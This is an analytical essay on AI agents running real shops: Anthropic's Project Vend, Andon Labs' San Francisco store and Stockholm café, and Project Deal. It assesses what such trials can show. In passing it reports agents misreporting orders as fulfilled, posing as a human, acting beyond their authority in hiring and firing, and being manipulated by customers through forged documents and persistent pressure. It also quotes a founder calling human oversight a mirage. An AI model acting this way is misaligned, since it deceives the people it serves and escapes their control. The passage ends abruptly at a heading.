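# AI-run shop trials: what they show about AI agents in commerce, and how publicity shapes them

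## The shops, who ran them and what was concluded

Since the spring of 2025, the AI company Anthropic and a startup, Andon Labs, have let AI agents run small shops that sell goods for real money. The first was a small refrigerator with baskets on top, in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. Others followed in a newsroom, on a San Francisco shopping street and in Stockholm. The companies and the press have treated the results as evidence of how soon AI could manage a business, and have reached opposite conclusions, sometimes about the same shop in the same week.

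An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. An agent that runs a shop must find suppliers, set prices, deal with customers who want discounts and keep track of what it has promised them. The model cannot do this unaided, so engineers build scaffolding around it: the prompts that set out its job, the tools it can use, a memory and sometimes other agents to help it. It needs a memory because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, its "context window". Anthropic explained in its June 2025 account of the first shop that the full history of the business would have overflowed that window, so the agent had a tool for keeping notes on such things as its cash balance. When an agent fails, the fault may lie in the model or in the scaffolding, and much of the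 argument about the shops is about which one was to blame.

These shops are field trials, not simulations. Andon Labs had earlier published a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which a model runs an imaginary vending machine business. In the second version, according to AI Engineer, the model runs the business for a simulated year, dealing with supplier negotiations and disruptions, and its score is the final bank balance. Anthropic wanted to see how such results carry over to the physical world. It reasoned that models are of limited economic use until they can work for days or weeks without human intervention, and that a vending business is a fairly simple way to test this.

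How much anyone can learn from such a trial depends on its external validity, which is how far the result holds for people, systems, measures and places other than those tested. A learner driver on a quiet housing estate, beside an instructor with a second brake pedal, is really driving, and the lessons show whether he can steer. They don't show that he is ready for a motorway in the rain, and a stalled engine doesn't show that he will never drive.

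### Anthropic and Andon Labs

Anthropic's Claude models ran the first shops. The company calls the work Project Vend, and it comes from its Frontier Red Team. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to find a system's weaknesses by making it fail, so a shop that fails in an instructive way is a useful result for this team.

Andon Labs built the hardware and software and stocked the shelves. According to AI Engineer, Lukas Petersson and Emil Fröberg founded the company in 2023 as Vectorview. Axel Backlund later joined as a co-founder, and Petersson is now chief executive. *Andon Labs*, a profile on the site of its backer Y Combinator, lists a team of eight. In that profile, the company calls the safety that comes from having people oversee or approve what an AI does ("humans in the loop") a mirage. It proposes to build organisations that run without humans in the loop, and to develop the methods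 of control that such organisations would need.

Petersson stated the ambition more bluntly in a podcast remark quoted by Observer: "Our vision is to automate everything". He added that where the automation fails, the failure shows how far away that future is. The founders justify the shops by saying that such businesses are coming regardless, and that they would rather run the first ones themselves and monitor every interaction. *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, an Associated Press story published by Republic World, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among the developers Andon Labs has worked with. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the firm opened a waiting list for its own product, Pion, the platform behind its shops, which it describes as an agent "designed to run any company fully autonomously".

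### How the office shop worked

Anthropic nicknamed its AI shopkeeper Claudius. The agent decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder, and it was supposed to avoid going bankrupt.

A sale typically began on Slack, a workplace chat service, where a customer asked for something. When one employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, Claudius searched the web and quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods. After finding a supplier, Claudius would quote the customer a price, but it could not buy the item itself. In the first phase Andon Labs, whose staff came to the office to fill the fridge, acted as the wholesaler, though nobody told Claudius this. In the second phase Claudius could browse suppliers' websites but still could not pay, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. Once somebody had bought and stocked the item, the customer collected it.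 Customers paid on a tablet beside the fridge or, in the later version, through a link that let Claudius collect the money before the order went out.

The machine at the Wall Street Journal worked the same way. The newspaper's Joanna Stern wrote, in an article republished by To Vima, that it had no sensors or door locks. Stern received the deliveries, loaded the shelves and logged the contents herself, and the agent's only information about the stock came from people.

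Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the company changed the model and much of the scaffolding for phase two. Claudius now had a customer database and a web browser, and could always see what it had paid for each item. New prompts made it check price and delivery time before answering a request. Anthropic also added two other agents. Seymour Cash, which had the title of chief executive, set sales targets and decided on requests for leniency towards customers. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius. Clothius designed T-shirts, hats and other merchandise.

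Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Market in San Francisco, has a corporate credit card and web access, which it used to find contractors and recruit staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes customers picking up a telephone to tell Luna what they want to buy, while human attendants greet visitors and restock the shelves. In the Stockholm café, baristas make and serve the coffee, and the agent, Mona, handles suppliers, permits, rotas and the menu. Customers can ring Mona from a phone on the wall, but they don't have to. According to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026), Mona becomes active roughly every 30 minutes to go through its tasks and is almost certainly inactive when a given customer walks in.

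### From the lunchroom to the high street

Phase one of Project Vend lasted about a month in the spring of 2025. Claudius lost money, most steeply on a batch of metal cubes that it sold for less than it had paid. It also gave discounts to nearly anyone who pressed for one, and around 1 April it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer. In phase two, Anthropic added a second machine in San Francisco and opened shops in its New York and London offices. By the time Anthropic reported on phase two in December 2025, weeks with a negative margin had largely disappeared. The company noted that the two phases can't be cleanly separated, because the engineers kept changing the system.

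By then Anthropic's employees had grown used to the shop and were attacking it less, so the company took it to people who would test it harder. The Wall Street Journal newsroom had Claudius for three weeks from mid-November 2025, first in the phase-one version and then with the newer model and Seymour Cash. Nearly 70 journalists had access, and they talked both versions into giving the stock away.

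Andon Labs moved from vending machines to larger premises in the spring of 2026. Running vending machines had become "too easy" for the best models, the company wrote in a launch post excerpted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and gave Luna $100,000 to open a shop. Luna forecast a profit within three months. The founders told KTVU, in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, that this was unlikely but that a profit was feasible over the life of the lease, since they intended to replace the model whenever a better one came out. The Stockholm café opened on 18 April.

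A shorter trial took place just before Fortune magazine's summit for chief operating officers at the start of June. About 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters asked an agent called Vendo to obtain items for attendees. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana and rejected a forged letter. It also lost track of several orders, recorded items as obtained when they were not, and ordered everything in a rush the night before.

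Both high-street businesses have stayed in the news. In August 2026, after forgetting the attendance policy it had written, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). A reporter from the news site SFGate visited in September and found the shop open, with no other customers inside. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still trading on 12 November, but was not making a profit and had fewer than ten purchases on most days. A Vietnamese report from the same week, Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), adds that Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer to avoid waste, and that people who came in for lunch were walking out again.

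| Trial | Dates | Place | Agents and models | Customers | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Spring 2025 | Anthropic's San Francisco office | Claudius (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | Anthropic employees | Lost money | Anthropic |
| Project Vend, phase two | 2025; results published in December | Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, New York and London | Claudius, Seymour Cash and Clothius (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) | Anthropic employees | Loss-making weeks largely disappeared | Anthropic |
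| Wall Street Journal | November to December 2025 | The newspaper's newsroom | Claudius (Sonnet 3.7), then Claudius with Seymour Cash (Sonnet 4.5) | Nearly 70 journalists | Gave its stock away and ended bankrupt | To Vima |
| Andon Market | From April 2026 | A shop in Cow Hollow, San Francisco | Luna (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the opening) | The public | Open in September 2026, losing money | Observer, Slashdot |
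| Andon Café | From 18 April 2026 | Stockholm | Mona (Google's Gemini, later an OpenAI model) | The public | Open in November 2026, no profit yet | Republic World, Kenh14, Tuutti |
| Vendo | Run-up to June 2026 | Fortune, for its summit in Arizona | Vendo (Fortune names no model) | About 25 editors and reporters | Lost track of orders, delivered just in time | Lichtenberg |

The models listed in the table are less certain than they look. Observer reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), mentions models from both Anthropic and Google. Business Today found that some accounts name Claude as the café's first model and others name Gemini; the Associated Press says Gemini. Readers would need to resolve these discrepancies before crediting or blaming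 a particular model for what happened in either business.

### Rival readings of the same shops

Anthropic concluded in June 2025 that if it were going into the office vending market, "we would not hire Claudius". It nevertheless thought that AI middle-managers were "plausibly on the horizon", though it conceded that this might seem counterintuitive given the shop's bottom line. Anthropic believed better scaffolding could fix or ease most of the shop's failures, and that general improvements in the models would take care of others. It also argued that an AI manager would not have to be perfect, and in some cases would only have to match human performance at a lower cost. The two conclusions are consistent, but the first is based on the trial's results, while the second is a forecast that later trials could support or undermine.

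By December Anthropic's forecast was firmer, and it described agents as "on the cusp" of being able to run a business by themselves. It added that a wide gap remained between a capable agent and a completely robust one, and that Claudius and the other agents still needed a great deal of human support, both to carry boxes and to get them out of trouble with customers.

Much of the press read the failures the other way. Stern saw the newsroom machine as a case study in how "inadequate and easily distracted" agents can be. Logan Graham, who heads the Frontier Red Team, saw the same three weeks as a list of things to repair. He told her that earlier models would have done far worse, and he expected Claudius or something like it to make its owner a lot of money one day. Neither disputes what happened in the newsroom, but they differ over whether the collapse of one year's model under deliberate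 attack predicts how later agents will behave in ordinary trade.

Coverage of the café was more sharply divided. On 12 May 2026, Landymore (2026) wrote in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the AI was "inexorably" driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS (2026) published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The café was then less than a month old, too young to justify either claim, and six months later it had neither closed nor made a profit. Reports of Andon Market's results also conflicted. Business Today repeated a report in April that Luna was profitable, while Observer cited Luna's own estimate of monthly costs, which far exceeded what the shop took in.

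Petersson makes the boldest claim. He told the Fortune summit that the machine in Anthropic's office was doing so well after six months that it became a little boring. After a year, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". He estimated that a vending business could be completely automated now, a company like Walmart in perhaps two years and health care in perhaps five. But he also said that agents do better in simpler operations and that Vendo had coped badly with many requests at once. The figures Anthropic published can't confirm his remark about humans, because they compare Claudius only with its own earlier weeks and not with a human shopkeeper. Backlund complains that a focus on the failures hides what the company wants to show, which is how capable the agents are.

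Some observers object to the trials themselves. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) objects on ethical grounds that Mona's emergency emails to suppliers and its botched permit sketch for the police took up the time of people who had never agreed to take part. He argues that a person should approve any message that affects outsiders. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in Andon Market beyond marketing for the startup, and admits that his own article adds to that marketing. The SFGate reporter who bought a root beer from Luna in September concluded that nobody had set the experiment up "to yield proper results". The reporter acknowledges that their own science education ended around the first year of college.

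## What can be inferred from one shop whose set-up keeps changing

A single badly controlled shop can be good evidence for one claim about AI agents and nearly worthless for another, but people who argue about Claudius, Luna and Mona often treat all such claims alike.

### Four kinds of claim

People use the shops to support four kinds of claim: that something can happen, how often it happens, what caused it, and what will happen elsewhere.

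One well-documented instance is enough to show that something can happen. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, so AI agents can make that mistake. It also found suppliers, quoted prices and completed sales, so they can do those things too. Researchers sometimes want to show only that an effect is possible, without expecting it to be common, as Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) point out in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, a standard textbook on field experiments. A single instance can also refute a claim that something always or never happens.

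Calculating a rate requires a count and a total to divide it by. Anthropic reports that in phase two, Seymour Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. That is an approval rate of nearly nine in ten, which is usable for one agent in one business. The rate at which AI-run shops go broke is much harder to estimate because it requires counting shops, and only a handful exist.

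A claim about causes needs a comparison. Shadish and colleagues define an effect as the difference between what happened to people who received a treatment and what would have happened to the same people at the same time without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the experimenter needs a good substitute, such as a similar untreated group. Their textbook also adopts three conditions from the philosopher John Stuart Mill: the cause came before the effect, the two are related, and no other plausible explanation remains. Project Vend has trouble meeting the third condition.

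Forecasts about other places need a further argument that whatever produced the result will also be present there. The textbook gives the example of a cancer drug, Endostatin. In the late 1990s a Boston team under Judah Folkman reported that it shrank tumours. Other respected laboratories could not reproduce the result, even with drugs shipped from Folkman's laboratory, until their scientists travelled there and learned how to make, store and inject the drug. It worked, but only under conditions that its discoverers did not fully understand. Andon Labs built the software for both Anthropic's shops and its own, so readers can't tell from the published results how far they depend on that company's methods.

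### Units, treatments, outcomes and settings

Shadish and colleagues describe every experiment by four elements: the units that receive the treatment, the treatment, the outcomes observed, and the setting. Questions of external validity arise for each element.

In phase one of Project Vend, the unit was one small business whose customers worked for Anthropic. The treatment was Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a particular set of prompts and tools. The main outcome was the shop's net worth over about a month. The setting was an office lunchroom, where Claudius charged $3.00 for a Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that stocked the same drink for free. Using this trial to predict whether a newer model could run a corner shop, judged by its annual accounts, means generalizing across all four elements at once.

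Generalising can mean going from one case to another of similar breadth, as well as from something small to something large. One of the textbook's examples goes from a preschool programme for poor Black children in Memphis to a similar one for poor Hispanic children in Dallas. Asking whether Claudius could run the vending machine at another software company is the same kind of generalisation. It is a far shorter step than Petersson's, from the office fridge to a company like Walmart.

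Even what these trials tested is easy to misdescribe, because the agent that gave away the newsroom's stock was not the product on sale. Logan Graham of Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails (built-in safeguards) than the versions Anthropic provides to its users. In a footnote to its phase-two report, Anthropic adds that it did not install new guardrails or classifiers (programs that screen text) against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) in either phase.

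It is hard to judge how much this matters. Extra safeguards might have caught some of the more elaborate tricks, but a filter for dangerous requests would not block a customer who politely asks for a discount. Anthropic also suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, and it trains the models it sells the same way. Anthropic could test how much the difference matters by running the deployed version in the same shop with the same customers.

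Another difficulty is naming what a trial has tested, which Shadish and colleagues call construct validity. In their example, nurses gave patients a short course before surgery that included facts about surgery and a tour of the hospital. If only the facts helped patients recover, "patient education" would be too broad a name for the cause. "Running a business" is also too broad a name for what Claudius did. In phase one, the agent did real research on products and set real prices. However, Anthropic notes that the agent's email tool for contacting wholesalers could not send real emails, and Andon Labs was the wholesaler. The trial therefore tested whether the agent could find suppliers on the web, but not whether it could get good terms from them.

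### Is a vending machine an easy case?

A single well-chosen case can support a broad conclusion. *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents damaged the brains of people who worked with them. The clinic looked for a workplace that followed every rule on cleanliness and air quality, rather than sampling workplaces at random. If workers there had brain damage, workers at more careless firms probably had it too.

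Flyvbjerg distinguishes "most likely" cases, where circumstances favour a theory, from "least likely" cases, where they are against it. A theory that fails in a most-likely case will probably fail elsewhere, and one that succeeds in a least-likely case will probably succeed elsewhere. Success in a most-likely case and failure in a least-likely case are only weak evidence about other cases. For example, someone who cannot swim a length of a pool could not swim the Channel, but swimming a length does not show that they could.

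Anthropic used this logic in June 2025. It called a small office vending business "fairly straightforward" and reasoned that failure would suggest that "vibe management" was not yet about to follow "vibe coding", which means describing a program loosely and letting an AI write it. Graham told the newspaper that the company chose a vending machine because it is the simplest real-world version of a business. Anthropic in effect chose the machine as a most-likely case for the claim that an AI can manage a business, and Claudius failed. By Anthropic's own reasoning, agents like Claudius were not ready to manage a business in the spring of 2025.

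Anthropic drew that conclusion about Claudius but not about AI managers in general, because it blamed much of the failure on the scaffolding. Shadish and colleagues regard this move as normal, though it can look like changing the rules after losing. When a programme tests badly, its supporters name some condition that might have changed the result, and later studies check whether they were right. The move becomes suspect only if nobody runs the later study, or if supporters offer a new excuse after every failure. Anthropic did run another phase with better scaffolding, and the shop improved. But a vending machine was supposed to be the easy case, so the improvement only weakly supports the firmer forecast that Anthropic made in December.

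There are two reasons to doubt that the shop was an easy case. One is that Anthropic and Graham judged the difficulty by human standards. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people, after seeing what a language model gets right or wrong, guess where else it will succeed. People guess in consistent ways, but the models do not always perform as expected. Where mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 can do worse on the tasks that people choose to give them. The study used test questions rather than shops, and its models date from 2024 or earlier, but Project Vend shows the same mismatch. A human shopkeeper would easily remember a decision to stop giving discounts, whereas Claudius announced such a plan and was offering discount codes again within days. Yet it easily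 found the Dutch suppliers, a task that might take a shopkeeper an afternoon. An agent could therefore fail at a business that people find simple and cope with one that they find hard.

The other reason is that an easy trade may come with difficult customers. Flyvbjerg once made this kind of error when he studied town planning in the Danish city of Aalborg. He chose Aalborg because rational planning was stronger there than anywhere else in the country. If powerful interests could override the planners there, he thought, they could do so anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through, he discovered that Aalborg's chamber of industry and commerce was also much stronger than those elsewhere. Aalborg was therefore an extreme case, with strong planners and a strong business lobby, rather than a most-likely case. Claudius had a simple trade, but its customers began trying to make it misbehave as soon as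 they could talk to it. Its failure with them is poor evidence of how it would have done with people who only wanted to buy a drink.

This reasoning works better for individual mistakes than for the shop as a whole. A customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. The agent, which had a web search tool, replied only that it would keep the request in mind. The customer was offering money rather than asking for a favour, and nobody had worn the agent down with arguments. Missing a sale under such good conditions is stronger evidence against phase-one Claudius than giving away a cube after a long negotiation. But this happened only once, so it doesn't show how often Claudius missed such chances.

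### How much one success proves, and how much three do

Suppose that every AI-run shop has the same unknown chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, and that one shop opens and succeeds. The lowest value of p compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the smallest p that would produce it at least 5% of the time. For a single shop, that value is 5%. One success therefore cannot rule out that 19 out of 20 such shops would fail.

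If n shops open and all succeed, the probability of that result is p multiplied by itself n times. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the lower bound:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For three successes in three attempts, the lower bound on the success rate is about 37%. Five successes in five attempts are needed to show that shops succeed more often than not, and 29 in 29 to show a success rate of at least 90%. By the same arithmetic, one failed shop is compatible with a true success rate as high as 95%, so a single bankruptcy is as weak a basis for conclusions about AI shops in general as a single profitable year.

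These figures apply only if the shops are independent, and Anthropic's are not. The machines in San Francisco, New York and London used the same agents and software and served employees of the same company. If the model gives way to polite pressure in one city, it will probably do so in the others. Within the business, Seymour Cash was supposed to correct Claudius's mistakes, but Anthropic found that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which the company thought natural because both ran on the same model.

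Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, who tend to give similar answers. Leslie Kish's formula converts the number of interviews into the number of independent ones that would be equally informative:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of any two members of the group. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the second always repeats the first. With three shops and a ρ of 0.8, the effective number is 3 / 2.6, or about 1.15, so the three shops provide only slightly more evidence than one.

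Nobody has measured the correlation, so 0.8 is an assumption for shops that have nearly everything in common. If it were 0.5, three shops would count as 1.5. Adding more machines of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never rise above 1/ρ, which is 1.25 when ρ is 0.8. Using 1.15 instead of 3 in the earlier calculation lowers the bound on the success rate from 37% to about 7%. The new bound indicates only the rough scale, because Kish devised the formula for the precision of averages.

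Counting weeks presents the same problem as counting shops. Forty profitable weeks at one machine may show that the business is stable, but they are not forty separate trials of whether an AI can run a shop. Anthropic's profit chart combines all the locations, so it can't be used to compare cities. Shops with different models, software and hosts would provide more information than a fridge in another Anthropic office.

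### Why the shop improved in phase two

Phase two is Anthropic's main evidence that its agents have become better shopkeepers. The shop's results did improve, but Anthropic's figures can't show why, because phase two had too many confounds, meaning other things that changed at the same time and could explain the improvement instead.

The model, the prompts, the purchasing procedure and the tools all changed, and Seymour Cash and Clothius joined the business. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to put logos on tungsten cubes, which made it much easier to sell some of them at a profit. The customers changed too. Anthropic reports that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Because the engineers kept altering the system throughout, there is no single point at which to compare results before and after.

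Comparing a business with its own past keeps the business the same, but more may have changed than the thing being studied. Shadish and colleagues illustrate this with infants who have phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that damages the brain unless a special diet begins early. A doctor could compare the same infants before and after they start the diet, but they will also have grown older and changed in other ways, and some of the damage may already be permanent. Claudius's early and later weeks differ in the same way, and its engineers were also deliberately changing everything they could.

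The fall in discounts is an example of how a before-and-after figure can mislead. After Seymour Cash arrived as chief executive, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. The fall in discounts may not be due to Seymour Cash alone, because Anthropic also credits better prompts with curbing unwise discounts, and staff were losing interest in asking for them. The 80% is a fall in the number of discounts, not in the share of requests granted. If employees had asked only a fifth as often, the number would have fallen by 80% even if Claudius had granted the same share of requests as before. Meanwhile, Seymour Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which give up the whole revenue from a sale. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

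Anthropic ranks the compulsory checks on price and delivery among its most effective changes. Quoted prices tended to rise and waiting times to lengthen, as one would expect if the checks were working, which is some evidence that they helped. But it does not show how much of the profit came from the checks, or whether Sonnet 4.5 would have looked up an item's cost without being told to. It may not even be possible to separate the effect of the checks from that of the new research tools, which Anthropic says also helped a lot. Claudius used those tools to carry out the checks, and an instruction to check a price is of little use to an agent that has no good way of doing so.

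An owner who cares only about one office shop can keep all the changes without knowing which ones helped. Anyone making a forecast needs to know, because each possible cause leads to a different forecast. If the new models produced most of the gain, other businesses can expect similar gains whenever a better model comes out. If the gain came from procedures and tools that engineers fitted to this particular shop after watching it fail, each new business will need engineers to repeat that process. And if some of the improvement came from customers getting bored, that part would disappear as soon as new customers arrived.

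Anthropic could have separated some of these causes. By the end of phase two it had four machines in three cities, so it could have run the old and new models side by side with identical tools, swapping them between machines every few weeks in a random order. Customers' loss of interest would then have affected both models alike. Four machines would still have been a small sample, but a difference in results would have been some evidence of a difference between the models. In the Wall Street Journal trial, the model and the management also changed together, so it did not provide this comparison.

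Anthropic's free-form approach had advantages. The company wanted to meet unexpected situations, and engineers who see a shop losing money have good reason to fix it at once rather than wait for a clean comparison. They can also learn from an agent's attempt to make an onion contract that American law forbids, with or without a control group. But a trial designed to find surprises is poorly suited to measuring the effect of any single fix.

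### Project Deal: a market with random assignment

In December 2025, the same month that it reported on phase two, Anthropic ran a far better controlled trial. Its report, *Project Deal* (2026), describes a one-week market for 69 employees of the company's San Francisco office. Each employee had a $100 budget and a Claude agent to trade personal belongings on their behalf. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices and in what style. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, and no person approved or stopped a deal.

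The company ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people later handed over the goods, and nobody learned which one until after the final survey. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

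The random assignment let Anthropic estimate the effect of the choice of model. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
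| Price of the same item, sold by Opus in one mixed market and by Haiku in the other (44 items) | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price when Opus was the seller, all four markets | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when Opus was the buyer, all four markets | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Participant's satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

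A difference of two or three dollars is considerable when the median price is $12, but the participants did not seem to notice it. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where the midpoint meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

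Randomisation dealt with the problems that spoil the comparison in phase two. Chance decided who got the stronger model, so keen hagglers and people with desirable goods were no more likely to get it than anyone else. Anthropic also compared each participant's number of deals across the two mixed markets, which removed the influence of their goods and instructions. The markets ran at the same time, so no group of customers could get bored before another began.

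A comparison in the same trial that Anthropic did not randomise shows why randomisation matters. Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, and the items they sold went for about $6 more. But these participants had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic took the asking prices into account, the difference shrank to around $1 and was no longer statistically significant.

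The price results are less certain than the number of deals. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but not the sales, and it acknowledges that its estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades. Simple averages are even less reliable because they cover different goods. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, and the blogger dgallitelli takes this 30% gap as a sign that the stronger model was exploiting the weaker one. But when Anthropic compared prices for the same items, having Opus as the buyer lowered the price by $2.45, less than half of the $5.55 difference between the averages. The blogger also notes that Anthropic neither registered its analysis in advance nor released the data, so outsiders can't check how much the results depend on choices made in the analysis.

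Random assignment also does not show what would happen if everyone had the stronger model. The agents in each market traded with one another, so a bargain for one participant was often a poor deal for another. The two extra deals measure an advantage over participants with a weaker agent, and some of that advantage might disappear if those participants had the stronger model too.

Randomisation also could not change who took part. The participants were volunteers from a company that builds AI, and they traded with colleagues using money the company had given them. One asked for a gentle agent because it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Anthropic calls the project a pilot with a self-selected pool and notes that it did not make the market especially competitive. Strangers with their own money at stake might bargain harder, try to manipulate each other's agents or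 refuse to let an agent close a deal unsupervised. The gap between the models could be wider or narrower in such a market.

Project Deal was not a shop either. Its agents didn't have to keep stock, pay suppliers or stay solvent from month to month. The trial supports the idea that a better model can improve commercial results by itself, which makes it more plausible that the new models contributed to the gains in phase two. It can't show how much they contributed, because Opus and Haiku 4.5 are a large and a small model of the same generation, whereas Claudius moved from an older model to newer ones. Bargaining over a second-hand bicycle is also only a small part of a shopkeeper's work.

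## Small sums at risk and costs left out of the profit figure

Nobody stood to lose much money in the office and newsroom shops, and the published results do not show what the shops cost to run. Small sums change how people behave. An owner who has put savings into a shop will stop a disastrous sale, while a researcher may let it go ahead to see what the agent does next. A shop can also look profitable because someone else pays some of its costs. Judging it as a business requires its full-cost profit, which is revenue minus every cost of running it, including rent, wages, model usage and donated labour.

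### What the office and newsroom shops could lose

Claudius began its newsroom job with $1,000, according to The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). A person had to approve the first version's purchases, but the second version could place orders of up to $80 by itself. This limits the loss from each bad purchase, but twelve $80 orders would still use up nearly all of the starting balance. The limit applies only to purchases, so it does not protect against bad prices. The second version collapsed when Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive, accepted forged board documents and everything became free.

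The first version of Claudius in the newsroom was more than $1,000 in the red by the time it had given away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine. In phase one of Project Vend, Anthropic had told Claudius that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. A real shop in that position has to close or find new money. The newsroom returned the PlayStation, and a newer version of Claudius took over the machine.

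The newsroom's cabinet had no locks, so payment relied on honesty, and theft would show up in the figures only if somebody counted the stock. At Anthropic, an employee told Claudius that several people had taken things from the fridge without paying. The agent tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone. A shop on the street has to pay for a guard, whereas an office shop can absorb the loss of a few drinks.

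The sums were just as small elsewhere. By late August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000 and more than 500 users, or about $2,000 per machine and at most $28 per user. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in to help.

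Because so little money was at stake, customers could make absurd requests and the operator could let them play out. One agent in the safety report launched a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including $50 of store credit. A customer ordered a thousand of these credits, worth $50,000, for $1,000. The agent agreed and let him pay with the credit he had just bought. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. When asked whether the promotion was viable, the agent estimated that the orders would cost about $493,345 to fill, against $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders. A shopkeeper who had made such promises to strangers might have been taken to court.

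### Costs missing from the profit charts

Anthropic's chart for phase one tracks the shop's "net value" over time. For phase two, Anthropic published one chart of profits for all locations combined and another of profit margins on the 15 best-selling products. The captions do not list the costs that Anthropic deducted. A margin is the gap between cost and price, so the product margins must account in some way for what the shop paid for its stock. It is unclear whether Anthropic deducted any other costs when calculating the profit figures.

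Even the cost of the stock is uncertain for phase one. Andon Labs, which helped run the trial, was also the shop's wholesaler, and Anthropic does not explain how Andon Labs set its prices. If Andon Labs charged only what it had paid for the goods, Claudius got the buying and delivery for free.

According to Claudius's phase-one prompt, Andon Labs charged an hourly fee for physical labour but answered questions for free. The published version has placeholders for the fee and the opening balance, so readers can't tell whether the fee was close to a normal wage. In phase two, Anthropic thanked two people for keeping the shelves stocked in their own offices and two others for sales advice, without mentioning any payment. Joanna Stern stocked the newsroom's machine as part of reporting her story.

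The hosts provided the floor space. Andon Labs bought the laser etching machine for the tungsten cubes. Anthropic does not say whether its chart subtracts the price of the machine from the profit on the cubes. If it doesn't, the chart makes the cubes look more profitable than they were.

It doesn't mention the cost of running the models either. Developers usually charge businesses by how much text a model reads and writes, so an ordinary shop would have had to pay for the long conversations between Claudius and Seymour Cash. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence".

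One of Seymour Cash's messages gives an idea of how much these costs could matter. In it, Cash set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter and forbade margins below 50%. Hitting that target at that margin would leave $7,500 after paying for the goods, or $2,500 a month, to cover everything else. That is a third of Andon Market's monthly rent. Cash also put revenue so far at $2,649.20 and the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. The error is small, but it is a reason to check any accounts the agents produce.

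The costs that Anthropic may have left out probably rose along with the reported profits, because phase two added two agents, two cities and an etching machine. The chart therefore may not show reliably whether the shop was improving. Free space and cheap labour also make it easier to turn a profit, so they weaken the evidence from a profitable week. They can't explain a loss, and phase-one Claudius lost money despite them.

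### Fewer discounts, more refunds

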